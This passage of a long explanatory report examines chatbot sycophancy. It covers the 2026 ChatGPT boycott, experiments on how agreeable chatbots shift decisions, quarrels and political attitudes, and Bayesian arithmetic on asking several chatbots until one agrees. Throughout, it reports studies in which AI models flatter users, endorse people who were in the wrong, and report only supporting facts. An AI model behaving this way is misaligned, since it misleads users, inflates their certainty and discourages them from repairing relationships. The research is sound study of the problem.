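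Users reacted immediately in the app stores. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) gives figures from Sensor Tower, another firm that tracks apps. On 28 February, American users uninstalled ChatGPT's app about four times as often as the day before, and downloads fell by 13%. Claude's downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store increased by 775% that Saturday, and that by Monday Claude was the most popular app on all phone systems in the United States.

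The number of people who left is much less certain. QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, explains that this count included people who shared boycott messages as well as people who cancelled subscriptions. The campaign's figure later rose to 2.5 million, which The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* traces to website pledges, social media shares and app usage data. Even if all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, they would have made up about 0.2% of the 1.1 billion monthly users that PYMNTS reports.

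In March, ChatGPT's share of chatbot users worldwide fell below 50% for the first time, and by the end of May it was 46.4%. The boycott may have contributed, but so may competition from Gemini, which had 27.7% by then. ChatGPT's share can also fall without anyone leaving, if rivals gain more of the new users.

The campaign was about the company and had little to do with ChatGPT's answers. Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* lists fears of mass surveillance, objections to political donations, and alleged ties to tools for screening job applications at ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Someone with these complaints might agree with ChatGPT's answers on immigration and still leave.

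Some of those who left may have moved to a chatbot that agreed with them less. In Timoneda's tests later in 2026, GPT-5.5 usually agreed with strong liberals about abortion, while Claude almost never gave them a verdict. If the models behaved similarly in March, a liberal who switched to Claude in protest at the Pentagon deal would have lost that agreement. The boycott is good evidence that switching is easy for people with a strong reason, but it doesn't show that people will switch because they disagree with a chatbot's answer.

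Such disputes can still influence later choices by giving a brand a political reputation. Shortly before Anthropic lost its contract, Donald Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company", according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 in the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of companies' reputations (Axios, 2026). This partisan gap also widened for Meta, Nvidia and X, so the Pentagon deal can't be the whole explanation.

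A company's reputation can be a poor guide to its chatbot's answers. OpenAI is now better regarded by Republicans, yet GPT-5.5 gave the most one-sidedly left-leaning answers in the Washington Post's test. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that even Democrats saw a left-wing bias in almost all the models in the survey whose respondents rated Grok the most left-wing. People who choose by reputation may therefore sort themselves by party without getting much more agreement from their chatbots than before.

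### Asking several until one agrees

None of these experiments, surveys or usage records shows anyone asking several chatbots the same contested question until one agreed. The choice experiments recorded which system people picked, and Apptopia recorded which apps they opened. The tenant's behaviour is plausible and easy to imitate, but its frequency is unknown.

Accounts of real voters mostly describe people who consulted one chatbot. The New Republic retells how Robert Siebelink, a 54-year-old Democrat in California, faced a ballot with 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded it to Claude, asked which candidates fitted his values, narrowed the race to two Democrats and finished the whole ballot in half an hour. Another voter, in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Both seem to have wanted to save time, and asking a second chatbot would have taken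 longer. But a few anecdotes can't rule out that some people try several chatbots until one agrees with them, especially as people who discard answers may not mention it to a reporter.

The records from X could come closest to an answer. If someone tags Grok under a post, gets an unwelcome verdict and then tags Perplexity, both requests are public and timestamped. Researchers could compare how often people ask a second bot after a verdict that suits their party and after one that doesn't. A higher rate after unwelcome verdicts would suggest that people were shopping for agreement, although some would only be checking a verdict they had good reason to doubt. To separate the two, researchers would also need to know whether people stopped asking as soon as a bot agreed with them.

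## What agreeable chatbots do to users, and whether users want them

A chatbot that favours the user's side doesn't necessarily push her further towards it. In the broadest experiment so far, people who talked to such a chatbot moved slightly away from their first inclination, compared with people who decided alone. In experiments on quarrels and politics, chatbots told to agree made people surer of themselves, and people preferred these chatbots to ones that opposed them. But except on personal matters, people showed little desire for more agreement than an ordinary chatbot gives.

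### Everyday decisions

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann ran a broad experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They had 1,510 American adults make ten decisions each, drawn at random from 30 that social scientists often study. Participants might decide how much of $3 to send to a stranger, estimate someone's tax bill, or say whether they supported a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

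Before each of ten decisions, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a substantial amount or little or nothing. They made three or four of the decisions without help. Before the others, they talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, usually starting with a ready-made message that included their leaning. The chatbot's instructions were meant to make it behave like ChatGPT and similar products. In half of the conversations, they also included a line telling it to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

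Even the ordinary version of the chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and it tended to agree with participants and flatter them in all 30 tasks.

To see what this did to decisions, the researchers split participants by their first leaning. If *U* is the average final choice of people who leaned towards a higher answer and *D* the average for people who leaned towards a lower one, the chatbot's effect is

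effect = (U − D with the chatbot) − (U − D without it).

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with positive values where the chatbot pushed the two groups apart and negative values where it drew them together.

| Condition | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups' choices | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 | – |
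| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 | −0.03 |

The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap, and both groups moved by about the same amount. The estimated effect was negative in 25 of the 30 tasks. The clearest exception was a question about how much participants would pay for two bags of coffee. Moral and non-moral tasks gave similar results, as did tasks with and without a right answer. The more sycophantic chatbot's effect was small enough to be due to chance.

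Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot told people things they had overlooked. Someone who leans towards keeping the $3 has probably already thought of reasons to keep it, so the few arguments for sharing are the ones most likely to be new to her. On tasks with a right answer, participants' errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot, which supports this explanation. The researchers also considered whether people had reacted against flattery. If they had, the more sycophantic chatbot should have drawn the groups closer together than the ordinary one did, but it did the opposite.

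Moving towards the middle isn't in itself an improvement on questions without a right answer. The researchers argue that decisions on these questions improved too, because participants became more certain that they had chosen well. This argument is less convincing, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty even more than the ordinary one but seems to have reduced errors by less. Some of the certainty may therefore have come from reassurance alone.

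Most experts had expected the opposite result. The researchers described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices more different. Only six predicted both that it would make choices more similar and that its sycophancy would work against this.

Participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic chatbot either. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. Participants asked to have the same chatbot again later about 65% of the time. This share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version, but the difference could be due to chance. For a few participants, the choice determined which chatbot they got.

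These differences are tiny, and smaller than the difference between the two underlying models. Participants were 5 to 6 points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o. They therefore cared more about which model they had than about how much it took their side. The experiment didn't include a chatbot less sycophantic than usual, so people may still like the amount of agreement they already get.

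A chatbot could also do more harm outside the experiment if people consulted it mainly on questions where it pushed them further. To test this, the researchers asked participants before most decisions whether they wanted to discuss that task with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later one. Participants tended to ask for help on tasks where they later found it useful. They wanted it more for complex tasks and tasks with a right answer, and less for moral ones. If anything, the chatbot drew choices together more on the tasks where they wanted help. It also had a larger moderating effect on people who used AI at least weekly than on less frequent users.

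The ordinary chatbot seems typical of what companies offer. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot. But all 54 received the researchers' system prompt and had no record of earlier conversations. A consumer app with a year of stored history could behave differently, especially on personal matters. Jain and colleagues found that information about the user made several models much more agreeable on such matters.

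### Personal conflicts

A quarrel with a sister threatens a person's self-image in a way that deciding what to do with $3 from a researcher seldom does. Experiments on quarrels have produced the most worrying results.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models approved of the poster's conduct 51% of the time.

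The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the difference, on seven-point scales, between participants who received approval and those who received criticism.

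| What participants rated | Imagined disputes (two experiments) | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 and +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |

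The effects were smaller, but still substantial for a single conversation, when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about what had happened than the chatbot did. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

Neither a warm, humanlike style nor being told that a person wrote the reply affected how strongly participants believed they were in the right, although they rated the advice more highly when told it came from a person. The content of the advice seems to have mattered more. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so participants had less reason to reconsider their own part in the quarrel. Many still called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair".

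The experiments don't show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from criticism. No group went without advice, and none received neutral advice, because Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. A man who has just quarrelled with his sister, for example, may already not want to apologise. The sycophantic chatbot may then leave his mind unchanged, while the critical one persuades him to make peace. In that case the sycophantic chatbot wouldn't have made him more stubborn, though he would still be worse off than with honest advice.

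The same applies to the ratings. They show that people prefer an adviser who takes their side to one who tells them they were wrong, but not that people would leave a tactful, balanced chatbot for a flattering one.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, come closer to measuring demand. They ran five studies with 3,075 participants in total, and one study lasted three weeks. They report that when participants could choose among AI response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one. Participants chose it because it made them feel most understood, although they didn't think its advice was better.

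This differs from what people wanted in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and the reason people gave may explain the difference. Someone estimating a tax bill wants the right figure, and flattery doesn't help her get it. Someone who has fallen out with a friend may want sympathy as much as advice, and a sycophantic chatbot gives her sympathy straight away. But according to these studies, talking to other people comes to feel harder and less rewarding over time.

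### Political opinions

The effects of agreement are smaller on political issues than in the quarrels Cheng and colleagues studied, but go in the same direction. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, another with one that questioned them, and a third with ordinary GPT-4o. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

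*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made participants' attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Ordinary GPT-4o didn't significantly increase extremity, though the researchers had predicted it would.

The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal health care. The third, with 1,183 participants, separated one-sided facts from validation, which usually come together in an agreeable answer. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, while others only expressed agreement or disagreement. Participants who talked to a sycophantic chatbot ended up more extreme than those who talked to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation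 mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

The tenant may therefore like one part of an answer and be influenced by another. Praise for her concern for her neighbours would make the chatbot pleasant to use, but a list of studies that all favour rent control would be more likely to harden her opinion, even in a dry tone. Similarly, in Conlon and Schwardmann's transcripts, the balance of arguments predicted the effect on decisions better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it least.

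Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones and chose to interact with them. They also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, participants rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. In one of the experiments for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than mildly sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of a mildly sycophantic one about 95% of the time. Those conversations were about personal and moral matters, so people may be less likely to recognise sycophancy in conversations about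 politics. People can also notice that a chatbot always agrees with them and still not think it biased. A tenant who believes that rent control works, for example, may think a chatbot that agrees with her has got the answer right.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) also tested the effects of information and tone separately, in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, where voters rank candidates instead of choosing just one. Researchers randomly gave participants AI search results biased for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The biased information strongly affected attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own.

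The researchers assigned the biased information at random instead of matching it to participants' views, so it was slanted but not sycophantic. Many participants probably had no firm view to confirm. Both the information and the tone had less effect on people who had come across ranked-choice voting before. This suggests that the users most open to influence are often those with the least reason to look for a chatbot that agrees with them. Someone who has already decided about rent control may look for such a chatbot, but its arguments will influence her less than they would influence someone new to the subject.

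### Partisans and neutral answers

Rathje and colleagues gave participants chatbots designed to take a side. The political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall studied the milder slant of models as companies had released them. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of paired answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model had written each answer.

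Stanford GSB reports that users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Users judged Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, which matches the results of the Washington Post's test a year later.

*AI's Political Architecture* reports that, in a later round of the research, Republicans rated the quality of Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats rated Democratic-slanted answers higher than the other two groups did. Partisans also disliked their own side's slant less than the other side's. But all three groups gave their highest ratings, by a wide margin, to answers that evaluators had judged unslanted.

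That result may overstate people's taste for neutrality, because it depends on which answers raters considered neutral. Rathje and colleagues' participants thought sycophantic chatbots were unbiased, so some of the "unslanted" answers may have been ones that raters agreed with. This might explain part of the margin, but not all of it, since even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in most of the models.

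Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to be neutral. This made the answers more ambivalent, and users saw less left-wing slant in them. Republicans then reported modestly more interest in using the models.

This could reflect demand for agreement just as easily as demand for neutrality. The models' usual answers leaned left, so a neutral answer was closer to what most Republicans already thought. Democrats are the better test, because neutral answers agree with them less than the usual ones did. If Democrats became just as keen on the neutral version, that would be good evidence that people want balance even when a slanted chatbot would agree with them.

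### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each experiment compared. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, included a group that decided without a chatbot. If they had compared only the ordinary chatbot with the more sycophantic one, they would have found that extra sycophancy pushed choices apart by 0.18 standard deviations. That result would have been true but would have sounded alarming, even though people who used the more sycophantic chatbot made much the same choices as people who used none.

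In the political experiment, a direct comparison between the validating and questioning chatbots would have shown a gap in extremity of about 5 percentage points, nearly half of it because the questioning chatbot made people more moderate. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the corresponding share could be anything from none to all of the effect.

The right comparison depends on what a user would otherwise do. If she would have made up her own mind, the benchmark should be the group without a chatbot. If she is choosing between a flattering chatbot and a frank one, it is better to compare the two directly, and in that comparison users of the flattering one consistently fare worse.

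The effect also depends on how sycophantic the chatbot is. Across the tasks and both versions of the chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann found that each additional percentage point of arguments supporting the user shifted the effect by about 0.011 standard deviations toward pushing people apart. If that trend held, a chatbot would stop drawing people together once about 80% of its arguments supported them. One that gave only supporting arguments would push them apart by about 0.2 standard deviations. This is a rough extrapolation from economic decisions, but it helps to reconcile the results. Rathje and colleagues told their sycophantic chatbots to validate the user, so those chatbots probably gave mostly supporting arguments, while ordinary GPT-4o gave a more even mix.

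The chatbot's degree of sycophancy can't explain the results on quarrels as easily, because Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Newer models may be less sycophantic, since the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-4o notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute also found more sycophancy when users wrote about hobbies and social relationships than when they wrote about medical or mental health topics.

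The kind of question probably matters for another reason. A chatbot can correct a user's view of a tax bill because it has information about tax that she lacks. When she describes a quarrel with a friend, almost all its information about the quarrel comes from her. It can't supply the friend's version, and it has little to set against hers unless it asks what the friend might say.

Agreement can mislead people even when a question has a right answer. In a classic puzzle, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the numbers had to rise by two, tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, and grew confident because each one fitted. The actual rule was only that the numbers had to increase. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people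 to discover a rule with feedback from an AI, which confirmed their guesses in some conditions and challenged them in others. Conlon and Schwardmann say the results suggest that using AI may strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation in this task. An example that fits a user's guess can be accurate without showing her that the guess is too narrow.

The political question in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, about incomes and inflation, had no obvious party line. The researchers accept that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects like gun control and abortion, which do have party lines and on which many people's views are part of their identity. Their results are therefore a better guide to how a chatbot would affect someone who mildly favours rent control than someone who has campaigned for it.

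The evidence on what users want is also limited because rating an answer is much easier than choosing a provider. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that had taken their side, but they gave up nothing by returning and had no rival to consider. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall hid the models' names, whereas people normally choose between named products and weigh agreement against everything else a chatbot does for them.

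People's demand for agreement may also depend on whether they compare chatbots. When the tenant compares three chatbots' answers, her choice resembles the one in Rathje and colleagues' study, where people preferred the chatbot that took their side. If she uses one chatbot every day, her situation is more like Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where people showed no wish for extra agreement.

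## What agreement found by asking around is worth as evidence

When the tenant tells her friend that an AI agreed with her, how far this should persuade him depends on how many chatbots she asked and what the others answered. Take the factual part of her question, the claim that rent control would not reduce the number of homes for rent in her city. Suppose a chatbot agrees with such a claim with probability *a* if it is true and *b* if it is false. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is *a*/*b*, and by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence,

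odds after the answer = odds before it × *a*/*b*.

If, for illustration, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, the ratio is 2.67. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 1 that the claim was true would have odds of 2.67 to 1, or a probability of 73%, after one chatbot agreed.

### One agreement out of four

Now suppose the tenant was prepared to ask four chatbots, and her friend learns only that at least one agreed. If the chatbots err independently, the chance that none of *n* agrees is (1 − *a*)^*n* when the claim is true and (1 − *b*)^*n* when it is false. The likelihood ratio of "at least one agreed" is therefore

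[1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*] / [1 − (1 − *b*)^*n*].

For four chatbots, the likelihood ratio is 0.998 / 0.760, or 1.31, which raises a 50% probability that the user is right to only 57%. As *n* grows, the ratio tends to 1, because a user who asks enough chatbots will find one that agrees with her whether she is right or wrong.

| Chatbots she was prepared to ask | Chance that at least one agrees, if the claim is true | The same, if it is false | Probability of the claim once at least one has agreed |
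|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| 2 | 96% | 51% | 65% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 76% | 57% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 51% |

The tenant knows more than her friend does. If the first three chatbots disagreed and the fourth agreed, each disagreement has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*), or 0.29. The full record gives

(0.2/0.7)³ × (0.8/0.3) = 0.062,

which is a probability of 6%. She has good reason to think she is wrong, while a friend who assumes she asked one chatbot would put the claim at 73%.

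It doesn't matter that she stopped because the fourth chatbot agreed. The same four answers in any other order would give the same 6%. Her mistake was to discard the three disagreements, and asking several chatbots would have helped her if she had counted those too. Suppose half the claims she checks are true. If she asks one chatbot and believes it, she will be right 75% of the time. If she asks four and accepts a claim whenever any of them agrees, she will be right only 62% of the time. If she accepts a claim only when at least three of the four agree, she will be right 87% of the time.

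### Chatbots that agree whatever the truth

If a chatbot agrees equally often with true and false claims, *a* = *b*, and no number of its agreements should change anyone's mind. Most chatbots are only partly like this. If one agrees automatically half the time and otherwise answers as in the example, *a* rises to 0.9 and *b* to 0.65, so its agreement raises a 50% probability to 58% instead of 73%. This kind of sycophancy makes disagreement rarer but no less informative, because the ratio for disagreement is 0.1/0.35, which is still 0.29.

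Users who don't allow for sycophancy can be misled even if they reason perfectly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* proves this for a user who states a guess, receives examples that the chatbot chose to fit it, and updates by Bayes' rule as if the examples were a fair sample of the world. Averaged over all the guesses users might state, belief in each hypothesis doesn't change, so users as a group learn nothing. But each user grows more confident in her own guess as she sees more examples that fit it.

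The accompanying experiment used a three-round version of Wason's 2, 4, 6 puzzle in which the rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Only 5.9% of participants found the rule with ordinary GPT-5.1, compared with 8.4% when the chatbot was told to give examples that fitted their guess and 14.1% when it was told to contradict it. The rate was highest, at 29.5%, when the examples were random, regardless of the guess. Someone checking a belief may therefore do better to keep it out of the question than to ask a chatbot to argue against it.

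A chatbot can mislead in this way without stating anything false. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational user who gives an opinion in each of 100 rounds. In each round the chatbot has two relevant facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports one. If the user states the false view, an impartial chatbot gives her a supporting fact 40% of the time. A chatbot that reports a supporting fact whenever it has one does so 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). This chatbot does what the tenant did, but within a single answer, where the user can't see what it left out.

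Some simulated users became 99% sure of the false view, more often with the selective chatbot than with the impartial one. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic reduced the danger but didn't remove it, because they still had to infer from its answers how sycophantic it was. The simulation used arbitrary settings, so it shows that rational people can be misled but not how many will be.

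### Chatbots that make the same mistakes

The figure of 6% assumed that the four chatbots err independently. The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out what happens when advisers don't. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A second adviser Y adds to the evidence from a first adviser X only if

P(Y agrees | X agrees and the claim is true) > P(Y agrees | X agrees and the claim is false).

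If the two probabilities are equal, Y's agreement adds nothing, even if Y doesn't follow X every time.

Four independent agreements would raise the probability of the tenant's claim from 50% to 98%. If three of the chatbots copied the first, the probability would be only 73%, the same as after one agreement. In the case where three chatbots disagreed and one agreed, copying would raise the probability. If the three were copies of one another, they would count as one disagreement, and the probability would be 43% instead of 6%.

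Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the leading chatbots may be less independent than their different brands make them seem.

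Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. When someone averages *n* equally noisy estimates whose errors have a correlation of *r*, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones, so these three models were worth about 1.2. That is probably too pessimistic. Spiro measured error as the distance between the forecast and what happened, so an event that nobody could have foreseen counts as a shared error. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure without having influenced each other at all.

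Taking a vote among models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Some of the shortfall may come from weak models having an equal vote, but models that were wrong also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Someone who asked all 15 would nearly always get the right answer from at least one, but she wouldn't know which, and choosing the answer she liked would not help her find it.

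Shared errors and knowledge also make it harder to shop for agreement. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Similarly, a user who believes that climate change is a hoax could ask many chatbots without getting agreement from any of them.

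Users can also cause independent chatbots to make the same mistakes. If the tenant sends all four the same leading question, or the same one-sided account of a quarrel with her landlord, their answers will share the faults of her message. If all four sympathized with her about the quarrel, they would all be relying on her account alone, and she is a party to it.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle behind Goldman's conclusion is not true in general. Most scientists who accept that the climate is warming, for instance, have not analysed the data themselves, but their agreement is still some evidence if they had good reasons for trusting the specialists. Goldman's inequality can allow for this, since people who choose their authorities well are more likely to follow them when those authorities are right than when they are wrong. Two chatbots that cite the same housing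 study may likewise add some evidence if each would have rejected a bad one, though the user still has only one study.

### The case for a friendly adviser

*The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) shows that a rational decision maker should sometimes consult a source that leans their own way, even if its advice is no cheaper or more pleasant than other advice. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) explains that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a policy in a way that neutral advice can't.

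*Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024) formalizes this reasoning. Suppose the tenant is 80% sure of her claim and can ask one source. The friendly source always agrees when she is right, and agrees half the time when she is wrong. The opposing source always disagrees when she is wrong, and disagrees half the time when she is right. If the friendly source disagrees, she must be wrong. If she follows its advice, she makes a mistake only when she is wrong and it agrees anyway. This happens 10% of the time, so she is right 90% of the time. If the opposing source disagrees, there is still a two-in-three chance that she is right, so she should keep her view whether it agrees or not. She is then right 80% of the time, the same as if she had asked nobody.

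Suen (2004) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*. Someone with a strong opinion gets little from an adviser who readily recommends the alternative, so she prefers a like-minded one, whose advice usually reinforces what she already thinks. Opinions can then polarise, and the bias can become permanent if information is costly. Free chatbots make permanent bias less likely if people use them to look for reasons to change their minds.

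Calvert's argument doesn't support shopping for agreement, because a friendly source is valuable for the times it disagrees, and those are the times when the shopper moves on to another chatbot. People can mishandle such disagreement even when they have no stake in the matter. Montanari and Nunnari paid 201 Americans to guess the colour of a ball. When an expert biased towards the likelier colour named the other one, its answer was certain to be right, but participants still failed to follow it about 17% of the time.

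The argument also depends on the kind of bias. *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018) found that the friendly source is the better choice when biased sources make false reports. When they leave out true information, the opposing source is better because it is more likely to report evidence that the user is wrong. In the experiment, as many participants always chose the friendly source as chose correctly.

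Chatbots often seem to show political bias by leaving things out. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot raised supporting arguments more often than opposing ones, and memory changed what ChatGPT emphasised in the Princeton audit. Someone who consults only one chatbot on a policy question may therefore learn more from one that leans the opposite way to them. This conclusion is tentative because each report in the economists' model settles the matter, and political arguments seldom do.

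A user who chooses a provider because she expects it to agree has to discount its agreement further. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and picks trusted peers because they believe in it too. Their agreement should count for far less than usual, even if each of them reached the belief independently, because the way they were chosen guaranteed that they would agree. Choosing a chatbot for its agreement on rent control likewise pushes both *a* and *b* towards 1 on that subject.

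Nguyen also distinguishes an epistemic bubble, which leaves out other voices, from an echo chamber, which teaches its members to distrust them. A user with one congenial chatbot may be in a bubble, and an answer from another could be enough to get her out of it. If she has learned to dismiss every other chatbot as biased, their answers won't make her doubt her view. Discounting a chatbot's answers when they fit its slant is reasonable if the user also gives extra weight to answers that go against it. A conservative who gives little weight to GPT-5.5 when it favours higher taxes should give it extra weight when it opposes them, unless he has told it his politics.

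### Questions of value

The tenant can't apply this arithmetic to the question of how much the security of current tenants should weigh against the interests of people looking for a home. That would require knowing how often a chatbot endorses true moral claims and how often it endorses false ones, and even if moral truths exist, there is no agreed list of them to test it on. Nguyen suggests that morality may be a "cognitive island", a subject where no empirical test can show whether a supposed expert really is one.

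A second chatbot can still help by giving the tenant reasons. It might point out that people who would move to the city if they could find a home have no vote there. Goldman distinguishes being persuaded by an argument's premises from treating a speaker's skill in debate as a sign of expertise. A moral reason can persuade the tenant through its premises. Once she understands it, she can weigh it herself, whether it came from a sycophantic chatbot or a neighbour. Hearing it from three more chatbots doesn't make it stronger.

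On a question of value, if she stops reading as soon as a chatbot agrees with her, she may never see the best reasons on the other side. If she reads all four answers and still favours rent control, she may hold her view for better reasons than before, but the number of chatbots that agree with her is no evidence that she is right.

### Cross-checking without shopping

Goldman lists five things that can help a layperson choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, whether other experts agree, how other experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their past record. He thinks the record may be the best guide, because a claim that only specialists can judge today, such as the date of the next eclipse, may become easy for anyone to check later. The tenant could ask each chatbot which buildings the proposed law exempts and compare the answers with the text. A good record on such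 questions is only a rough guide to contested ones, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether laypeople can reliably settle disputes by judging the experts.

To cross-check a claim fairly, a user should choose the chatbots and the wording before seeing any answers. The question shouldn't reveal which answer the user hopes for, and it should be asked in new chats with memory and custom instructions off. The user can also put the opposite claim to each chatbot in a separate chat. If a chatbot agrees with both, its agreement is little evidence for either, because it is about as likely to agree with a false claim as with a true one (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

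She then has to count every answer, including the balanced ones and the refusals, and check whether those that agree rely on the same study. If she doubts an unwelcome answer, she can reasonably ask for its sources or try another chatbot, but she should examine a welcome answer just as closely. She will often learn more from reading the study itself than from asking a fifth chatbot. When she tells her friend, she should say how many chatbots she asked and how many agreed.

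## What competition leads providers to offer

How much a user can learn by comparing chatbots depends on what their makers choose to offer. Economists first studied this kind of choice in newspapers, whose readers may also prefer to be agreed with. They built models that treat readers' tastes as fixed, and used them to work out what kind of news would earn a paper the most money.

### Newspapers and their readers' beliefs

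Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, modelled readers who dislike news that contradicts their beliefs, and newspapers that slant the news by choosing which facts to print. For example, two newspapers could give opposite impressions of a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3% without printing anything false. One could report that 200,000 more people are out of work and quote an economist who blames the government. The other could report a rise of just 0.2 points and quote a strategist who thinks it's a good time to buy shares.

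In the model, a paper receives data *d* and reports *n* = *d* + *s*, where *s* is the slant. A reader who believes *b* and pays a price *P* gets a benefit of

U = u − c·s² − k(n − b)² − P,

where *u* is the basic value of reading the news, *c* is her dislike of slant for its own sake and *k* is her dislike of contradiction. The report that suits her best is

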